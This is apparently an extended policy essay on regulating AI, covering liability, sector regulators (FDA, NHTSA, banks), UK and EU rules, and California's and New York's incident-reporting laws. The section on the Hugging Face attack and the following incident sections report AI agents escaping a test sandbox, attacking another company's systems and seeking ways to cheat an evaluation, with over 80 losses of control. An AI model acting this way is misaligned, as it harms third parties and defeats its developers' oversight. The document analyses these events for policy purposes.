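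### Using a safety standard and liability together

Shavell concludes that regulation and liability usually work better together than either does alone. The regulator sets a minimum level of care, and firms also pay for any harm they cause. The minimum can be lower than it would be without liability, because firms that know they are especially dangerous will exceed it to avoid damages. This lower minimum makes regulation less costly for safer firms.

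The result changes if liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the minimum standard, in which case the regulator should set the standard as though liability did not exist. At the other extreme, if firms could always pay and victims always sued, liability alone would be enough. Harms from frontier AI probably span this whole range. A large developer can pay for a data leak and may well expect a lawsuit, so a light standard is enough for that risk. For a disaster costing $100 billion or more, the regulator should assume that liability will contribute little.

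The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that compliance with a safety standard should reduce a firm's penalties in some cases and remove its liability entirely in others. When an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the firm, they argue, the risk of litigation may discourage the firm from a project that society wants. AI companies obviously stand to gain from this argument, but it is reasonable if officials can judge the risk accurately in advance. If they cannot, removing liability also removes a developer's financial reason to deal with a danger that it knows about and the regulator missed. For now it seems safer to let compliance reduce a developer's liability than to let it remove that liability.

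### Who should pay for harm from AI

The general theory of liability has one injurer and one victim, but with AI there are usually several companies in between. *Acting with AI* (2026) reviews a line of legal scholarship that favors strict liability. David Vladeck argued in 2014 that advanced AI fits the law's assumptions about who acts for whom so badly that strict liability might be the only stable way to allocate the cost of harm. Other scholars would treat a harmful system as a defective product.

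The paper recommends dividing responsibility according to how the person and the AI system worked together. If the system was a simple tool with a defect, product liability applies. If it planned and carried out extended work like an independent contractor, the developer may be responsible. If the two shared the decisions, a court would compare their faults and ask whether the person had enough information to exercise real judgement. This seems fair to a user who was misled by an agent, but it requires investigating every case in detail, and strict liability would avoid much of that expense.

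*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) is more pessimistic and cites a growing literature that finds both strict and fault-based liability inadequate for AI. It still calls for more attention to what happens after harm, because no list of risks drawn up in advance can anticipate everything a system does in use. The questions it describes as neglected include who is responsible, what compensation would be fair, and whether victims can get it in time, which would matter to hospitals that have to wait six years for a judgment.

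Holding the developer liable may not lead it to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model by the token to companies that build products on it. Liability makes safety work more valuable to the provider, because fewer accidents mean lower damages. But it also makes each sale less profitable, which weakens the provider's reason to invest in the product at all. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the costs. In one case, the provider charges its customers more, and neither safety spending nor anyone's profits change.

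That result depends on whether the provider can pass on the whole cost, which would be harder if a competitor with a safer model could charge less. It also depends on how much safety work reduces damages. Damages act like a sales tax if they are the same for every token whatever the provider does, but if better safeguards reduce them substantially, the provider can increase its profit by investing in safeguards. A legislature that wants liability to improve safety should therefore make damages depend on how safe each model is, which again requires somebody to measure that safety.

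### Stoica's safety management system

In a Fortune essay, Stoica tries to combine these ideas by proposing an AI safety management system. Aviation regulators use the term "safety management system" for the procedures by which an airline finds and controls hazards, and requiring one is a management-based rule. Stoica associates the AI version with outcome-based rules, but several of its parts are management-based.

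| Part of the proposal | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| Conduct that is illegal for a human stays illegal when AI carries it out or enables it | Outcome-based |
| Rules target demonstrable harms | Outcome-based |
| Independent assessors continuously examine behaviour in real use | Measures outcomes, but requires a management process |
| Developers monitor their systems, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly | Management-based |
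| Testing and certification provide a baseline | Before-the-fact |
| Duties increase with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure | Depends on the duty |

Continuous assessment is the most valuable part. It is like measuring a car's exhaust on the road, and in New Zealand it might have revealed the rotting frames before builders put up thousands more. It works best for harms that are frequent enough to count, which biological attacks are not.

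The rule about illegal conduct leaves difficult questions open. Many crimes require intent, and a court would have to decide whose intent counts when an agent commits fraud that neither its user nor its developer wanted. Stoica adds that regulation should not reach beyond what is illegal for a human. Read strictly, that limit might prevent a rule against conduct that is harmless when one person does it but harmful when 100,000 copies of a model do it at once.

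His safe harbours need the most care. They would protect developers that monitor their systems in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly. Without such protection, a company may hide incidents for fear that victims will use its reports in court. But if the protection covers damages, a solvent developer that already qualifies would save nothing by taking the $300 million precaution, because it would no longer pay for the disaster. The legislature would then have to know about the precaution in advance and make it a condition of the safe harbour. A narrower safe harbour could waive fines for late or incomplete reports but leave victims' claims intact.

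## AI under existing regulators

Opponents of licensing often argue that AI needs few new laws because medicine, transport and finance already have regulators. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants governments to regulate AI products. These three fields are a fair test of the argument because all three used AI long before ChatGPT. Their regulators also work very differently. The FDA authorises many medical devices before sale, federal car regulators mostly act afterwards, and bank supervisors examine how each bank manages its risks.

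### Medical devices

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States usually needs the FDA's authorisation. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which typically requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification. Most companies use the 510(k) route and show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

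The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. About three-quarters are for radiology, where software looks for signs of disease in scans.

Few AI medical devices go through anything like the drug trials that people usually have in mind when they call for "an FDA for AI". The FDA often authorises a new program simply because it resembles an older one. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a consultancy that serves the industry, cites a review of 691 devices. The review found randomised trials cited for only 1.6 per cent of them and effects on patients' health reported for fewer than 1 per cent. Recalls eventually affected 5.8 per cent of the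 devices, mostly because of software defects.

The FDA has a sensible way to regulate software that changes after sale. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make them and how it will assess their effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency completed its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. In one count of 2025 clearances, 30 of the 295 AI devices had a plan.

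A licence for frontier models could borrow this idea, which partly answers Stoica's objection to certifying a system at a single point in time. However, the manufacturer must be able to describe the change in advance. The maker of a scan reader may know that it will retrain the software on images from a new scanner, but a frontier developer often does not know what abilities its next round of training will produce.

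Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, has been harder for the agency. Mesko reports that as of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses it. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, an approach that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) broadly supports. The agency is also considering whether some devices should have to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, somewhat as doctors do, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). By November it had received hundreds of comments but had yet to develop its policy, as reported by Reuter (2026),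 in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

A few generative AI products are reaching patients through an FDA pilot called TEMPO. The FDA intends not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation for selected digital devices, and in return the manufacturers must report real-world data. MedTech Dive reports that four companies have joined, including Limbic, whose AI service provides cognitive behavioural therapy. Two of the four products use generative AI, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The FDA has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot.

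The pilot tests on a small scale whether evidence from use can replace approval. This approach should work for blood pressure, which clinicians measure routinely. It is riskier for therapy, because a patient who gets worse may stop using the service and drop out of the data.

The FDA's authority also depends on what a manufacturer intends its product to do, so a general chatbot does not normally become a medical device just because people ask it about chest pain. The Chamber of Commerce wants the agency to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. That would be reasonable for a hospital's scheduling tool, but it could also exclude the chatbot that patients consult before they see a doctor.

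### Driverless cars

No federal agency approves a new car before it goes on sale in the United States. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can later test it, investigate defects and order a recall. NHTSA wrote most of these standards for cars with human drivers, so a car can comply without anyone showing that its software drives well. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies that operate automated cars to report crashes, including many minor ones.

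California also requires permits, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separately for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission as well.

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to offer paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars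 to change their software.

California's permits did not prevent the crash, and the commission had expanded the service less than two months earlier. But because Cruise needed a permit, the DMV could take its cars off the state's roads within about three weeks, without waiting for a court or a federal defect investigation. After-the-fact rules also depend heavily on honest reporting. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and admitted to filing a false report.

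Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a much better record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes the following rates per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
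| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, whereas human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, excluding freeways. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, Waymo gives more weight to those where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate.

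The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo has not shown that it is this much safer than a sober, attentive person. The company does the analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. The differences are too large for these problems to explain easily.

Waymo's self-driving cars are a strong example of regulating by outcome. If a bad software update doubled their injury rate, 10 million miles of driving would produce about 13 injury crashes instead of seven. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could notice the change within weeks. People would be hurt in the meantime, which is one reason Waymo also prepares a safety case before it releases new software. The company does not treat its crash statistics as proof that the cars are safe enough.

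### The rule of three

The statistics are much weaker for deaths because fatal crashes are rare. Suppose a harm happens with probability r in each trial. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

If this chance is 5 per cent, rn is about 3. Someone who has seen no events therefore needs about 3/r trials to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the figure of 3,000 conversations for simulated deployment comes from it.

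| Harm | Rate to rule out | Trials needed without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tax advice | 1 in 1,000 answers | 3,000 answers |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million miles |
| Death on US roads | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| AI catastrophe | 1 in 100 years for each developer | 300 years |

Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, but the company says it still cannot draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths in the places where it operates. The 275-million-mile threshold assumes no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million miles. The national death rate used for comparison also covers freeways and country roads, where the risks are different. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, so a new version could be more dangerous than the record suggests.

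The last row uses the invented figure from the example of the $300 million precaution, a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. Ten developers with the same risk would need 30 years without a disaster to show that the rate was below 1 per cent, and another 30 to show that the precaution had halved it. No frontier model stays in use for anywhere near that long, and a disaster might happen while a regulator waited for the evidence.

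Outcome-based rules suit frequent harms such as minor crashes, billing errors and bad advice, because the regulator can measure how often they occur, compare firms and respond before the total damage is very large. For rare catastrophes, years without an event provide little evidence of safety, and the first event is the harm the rule was supposed to prevent.

### Banks and their models

Three federal agencies supervise most American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Banks have used statistical models for decades, for example to predict which borrowers will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused.

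The agencies replaced their earlier guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes good practice, such as examining a model's design, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes and monitoring it in use. Independent experts should be able to challenge the model and have the authority to get it changed. These methods work well for loans because a large bank sees thousands of borrowers repay or default every year.

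However, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must still manage these tools under the general expectations that apply to everything they do, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The agencies plan to request information about how banks use them but had not done so as of July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

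Finance is a weak example of a sector that already has the rules AI needs, because its main guidance on models leaves out the newest kind. The agencies may have been right not to apply rules for credit scores to chatbots, and other laws still apply. For example, lenders must give rejected borrowers the reasons for the decision, whether a person or a program made it.

Banks also buy many of their models from other companies. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods, but still expects the bank to check that the product works. A bank can test whether a chatbot answers customers correctly, but it cannot easily find out whether the developer protects the model's weights from theft or whether the model has hidden, misaligned goals.

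### Britain's approach

Britain's general policy is to rely on existing regulators. In 2023 the government asked them to apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. It did not create an AI regulator or give the principles legal force. A minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, has described the aim as having AI "regulated at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors".

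Even under this policy, some sectors require permission in advance. For example, self-driving cars will need government authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets the safety standard at that of a careful and competent human driver.

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, written in mid-2026, oliritchie, a Labour supporter who had co-written a book chapter on British AI regulation, urged a government led by Andy Burnham to keep that promise. The proposal would add safety requirements for models, including compulsory tests before release, and leave the sector regulators in place.

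Part of the argument for regulating developers directly is efficiency. If every model should resist attempts to bypass its safeguards, the government can require this of a handful of developers or of the thousands of businesses that use their models. Most of those businesses lack both the expertise and the access to fix a weakness. This argument is convincing, and it weakens the common assumption that leaving models unregulated reduces the total regulatory burden.

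UK AISI cannot compel a company to take part in its tests or to act on the results. The institute evaluated Mythos Preview, but the British government had no formal influence over Anthropic's decision about who could use the model.

One objection is that companies might share less with UK AISI if a regulator could use the information against them. oliritchie would keep the two bodies separate and strictly limit what they share with each other. That might preserve the companies' trust, but a regulator without UK AISI's findings would have to repeat the institute's tests or decide on worse evidence.

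Critics also doubt that Britain could achieve much alone, since a pandemic that starts elsewhere would still spread to Britain. The essay accepts that this objection has some merit for the most severe risks, but argues that Britain could still keep out a model that is too easily persuaded to have sexual conversations with children. So although national rules for models are usually proposed to prevent catastrophes, they may work better against ordinary harms.

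The government still largely follows its policy of regulating AI at the point of use, although it is considering the national security measures that Figueiredo reported.

### High-risk uses in the European Union

The European Union also regulates AI by use, but requires companies to do much more before a system reaches the market. The AI Act treats certain uses as high-risk. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Annex I covers AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices.

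The company that provides a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which documents that the system meets the Act's requirements for its intended purpose. For most uses in Annex III, the company does this assessment itself and no official has to approve the result, so the process is more like American car certification than licensing. A product in Annex I goes through the procedure in its own safety law, which often involves an outside assessor.

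These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III were due to apply. The Annex III rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 and the Annex I rules from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Steptoe.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national systems for assessing conformity were late, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The Act requires a system to be accurate and robust, for instance, but companies were still waiting for standards on how to demonstrate this. These delays suggest that governing uses may not be simpler than governing models, since the EU had to prepare for many kinds of product and train authorities in 27 countries, whereas only a few companies build frontier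 models.

The amendments also give sector laws a larger role. The European Commission may now limit overlapping duties where a product's safety law already protects people as well as the AI Act would. Machinery now falls largely under its own regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements.

One new rule, by contrast, applies whatever sector the customer belongs to. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. This is close to a duty of care for developers, and it addresses a problem that regulators of medicine, cars or banks would not have dealt with.

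### Models that serve every sector

Suppose a bank, a hospital and a driverless car company all use the same general model to write software. After an update, the model adds a subtle security flaw to the code it writes. Bank supervisors can order the bank to fix its systems, the FDA can act if the flaw affects a medical device, and NHTSA can order a recall of the cars. None of these regulators is responsible for the model itself. Each may treat the flaw as one company's mistake, while the developer keeps supplying the model to thousands of other customers.

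A criminal who uses a model to attack hospitals is even further outside this system, because the criminal is not a regulated business. Health officials can require hospitals to improve their defences but have no authority over how the developer checks its customers.

Defenders of the sector approach reply that governments can close these gaps without licensing models. Regulators could share incident reports, which would help them notice when failures in banks and hospitals have the same cause. A central expert body could test each major model once and give the results to every regulator, so bank supervisors would not need to hire their own specialists in biological weapons or hacking. UK AISI already does some of this work.

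This would solve much of the problem of knowledge. Coordination alone would not solve the problem of authority, because regulators that cannot give orders to a developer separately cannot do so together. They could still put pressure on the developer through its customers. If banks, hospitals and car companies could use only models that had passed the central body's tests, a developer that refused to take part would lose valuable business. Hadfield's registry relies on the same incentive.

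Pressure from customers would probably work for faults that affect regulated businesses. It would do little about a developer that earns most of its money from individual subscribers, or one that publishes its weights for anyone to download. For those cases the central body would need powers over developers. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, already has some, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus expanded its enforcement role. Such a body could set outcomes, investigate incidents and order a developer to fix a fault without requiring licences. But it would be a new regulator for models, which supporters of the sector approach usually say AI does not need.

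## How much evidence should come before a rule

A government has to decide how much evidence it needs before giving a regulator power over AI developers. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

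### Reasons to wait

Early rules can outlast the assumptions behind them, as the EU's compute threshold has done. Early forecasts of harm can also be wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. A licensing law based on that fear would have covered models that hobbyists can now train cheaply.

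Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, make the best-developed argument for patience in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They argue that a model's abilities can improve much faster than hospitals, banks and factories can reorganise their work around them. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". If that is right, governments will usually have time to see a harm developing and respond to it.

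Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies would create single points of failure and leave everyone else with less experience of defending against AI. They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. For example, a request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and browsers are better places to stop phishing.

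For the hospital chain in the earlier example, resilience would mean offline backups, separate networks for each site, and AI tools that find flaws before criminals do. These measures make sense under any theory of AI. However, the slowness that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor also affects defenders. A hospital may need a year to buy and install new security software, while a criminal gang can start using a new model the day it comes out.

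*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this does not show that AI resembles past technologies. But the essay accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing AI-equipped adversaries cannot safely slow its own defences. Unlike the case for waiting, the case for resilience therefore does not depend on the forecast of slow change.

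It would also be wrong to cite Narayanan and Kapoor against every new rule. They object to extraordinary interventions, which would include most licensing schemes but not a duty to report accidents. They call reducing uncertainty a first-rate policy goal, and they support incident reporting, transparency requirements and whistleblower protection. A review in the online law journal Jotwell adds that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

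### Reasons not to demand proof first

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that too high a standard of proof leads lawmakers to systematically neglect some risks. Developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Some harms are also far harder to measure than others, and unprecedented harms have no record to study. A lawmaker who counts only published findings will therefore underestimate risks that companies conceal or that have not yet caused harm.

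Their historical examples are tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. The comparison is a useful warning about companies that know more than they publish, but a weaker guide to when governments should act. By the mid-1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, so the tobacco case shows the harm of ignoring good evidence. Governments deciding how to respond to the risk of AI catastrophes often have much less evidence. Some people who ask for more, including Narayanan and Kapoor, also have no AI product to protect.

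Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. They list 15 ways to do this, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They do not conclude that governments should impose strict limits on suspicion alone. Several of their 15 measures also appear on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, so the two camps disagree more about the size of the danger than about what a legislature should do next.

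### When waiting pays

Suppose a rule would cost developers and their customers $1 billion a year, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger it addresses is real. If the danger is real, the rule would prevent $10 billion of harm a year. The expected benefit is 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 billion a year, which equals the cost.

Suppose also that two years of good evidence would settle whether the danger is real. A government with that evidence would keep the rule only if the danger was real, so the expected net gain would be 0.1 × ($10 billion − $1 billion), or $0.9 billion a year.

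| Choice | Net gain, first two years | Net gain, each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, repeal if unnecessary | $0 | $0.9 billion |
| Adopt now, never repeal | $0 | $0 |
| Wait, and evidence arrives | $0 | $0.9 billion |
| Wait, and no evidence arrives | $0 | $0 |

Waiting is the better choice only if the government would be unable to repeal a bad rule, which is what supporters of patience worry about. Casper and colleagues worry that the evidence would not appear without the rule, in which case acting is better.

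The example leaves out two things that could change its conclusion. Firms can't recover what they have already spent on compliance if a rule is repealed. And if the danger is a pandemic, one could begin during the two years of waiting, and the evidence would then come from the deaths it caused.

### Rules that produce evidence

A rule that mainly requires information is less burdensome than a licence and can supply the missing evidence, which explains much of its appeal. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued that evidence should shape policy and that policy should in turn speed up the production of evidence. Ion Stoica, who opposes certifying models in advance, was a co-author.

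California took up the idea after the SB 1047 veto, when Newsom asked a group of academics for a framework. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) summed up their approach as "trust but verify". According to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, a law firm's summary, the report recommended transparency, adversarial testing, outside audits and incident reporting as ways to generate evidence. The report also used the histories of tobacco, climate change and the internet to argue for early action. The internet's early designers gave security little attention, and later engineers have struggled to add it. Concern about lock-in can therefore also support acting early, since companies may lock in a bad design while a government waits to avoid locking in a bad law.

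The California Frontier AI Working Group warned that "adverse events" are hard to define for incident reporting and that governments might lack the resources to monitor the reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The warning about definitions proved accurate within about a year.

SB 53 put part of the report into law, and even some opponents of heavy regulation approve of the act. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, praises it for building rules "around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms" while still collecting information for later laws.

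### What the three laws require

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for models with systemic risk all require developers to manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. None of the three makes a developer wait for an official to approve a model.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
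| Safety plan | Large developers publish one | Large developers publish one and register | Developers assess and reduce risks; signatories of a voluntary code send their plans to the AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on critical risks | General state labour law | The EU's whistleblower directive |
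| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a safety plan must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, how it protects its models, and who is responsible inside the company. The company may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that the report covers the model's abilities, intended uses and limits, the results of risk assessments, and whether outsiders took part in them.

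Large developers in California must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This is one of the law's better ideas, because a company may use its most powerful model for months before customers see it.

The American fines are small. A $1 million fine equaled about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. In Europe, a company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion in fines. The American laws probably depend more on embarrassment and the threat of stricter legislation than on the fines.

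California's SB 53 makes the promises in a company's published safety plan binding, but the state has no routine way of checking that the company keeps them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) expects enforcement to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That seems too harsh on the law's incident reports and risk assessments, but it is accurate about the plans.

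### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating experimental models in a research environment that should have been closed. Hundreds of AI agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

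Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had been in force for six months, yet the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company's computers can fall outside all of these categories.

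The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack. It would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own or a serious failure of controls. Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, now argues that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The attack is evidence for the bill's definition of an incident, but not for every other part of it.

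Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's other incidents comes from the company's own announcements and an investigation under laws not specific to AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal inquiry and served a subpoena on the company in late September. According to the complaint he filed on 16 November, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta wants the court to impose civil penalties and make OpenAI change its practices.

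Supporters of outcome-based rules can fairly point out that a subpoena revealed more than a reporting law did. But Bonta began asking questions only after a victim had noticed the attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, an investigator who relies on lawsuits may wait months to learn what a routine report could have contained.

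### The record by December 2026

California has not published a count of the incident reports it has received. Its Office of Emergency Services, which collects them, must produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

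New York is still preparing. In September, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI office (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's reports will also be secret, and its definition of an incident has the same gap as California's. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the statute as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

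The European rules might have covered the Hugging Face attack. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. It is less clear whether the EU's duties apply to an unreleased experimental model. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power.

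### What incident reports could reveal

Losses of control during testing apparently happen often enough to count, unlike catastrophes. Suppose a developer reports 80 of them one year and 40 the next, with the same amount of testing. If the incidents are independent, chance alone would typically change the count by about √(80 + 40), or 11, so a fall of 40 would be strong evidence that containment had improved. A regulator could learn this in two years, whereas learning it from an absence of catastrophes would take centuries.

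The calculation needs two corrections. One faulty sandbox (the closed environment in which a developer tests a model) can cause dozens of escapes, so incidents are not really independent. A regulator also needs to know how much testing took place, just as Waymo's crash figures would mean little without the number of miles driven. SB 53 requires a report to include the date and nature of an incident, but not the hours of testing behind it.

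Counts of escapes would be misleading for comparing companies, at least at first, because a developer that monitors its agents carefully will find more escapes than a careless one and might look worse. Some companies may notice very little. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

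Incident reports will also miss much of the harm done by users. A criminal who uses a model to write part of an attack on a hospital does not tell the developer, and the hospital may never learn which model was involved. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of skill among programmers, have no date on which a 15-day reporting deadline could start.

Employees might fill some of these gaps, but SB 53's special protections cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A network engineer who notices that test agents have reached the internet may not qualify, even though the engineer could be the first to know.

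Keeping reports secret encourages frank reporting and keeps useful details from attackers, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking conclusions based on those reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials in one state notice a pattern that officials in another had seen, but researchers would still need at least anonymised data.

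### What should change the rules

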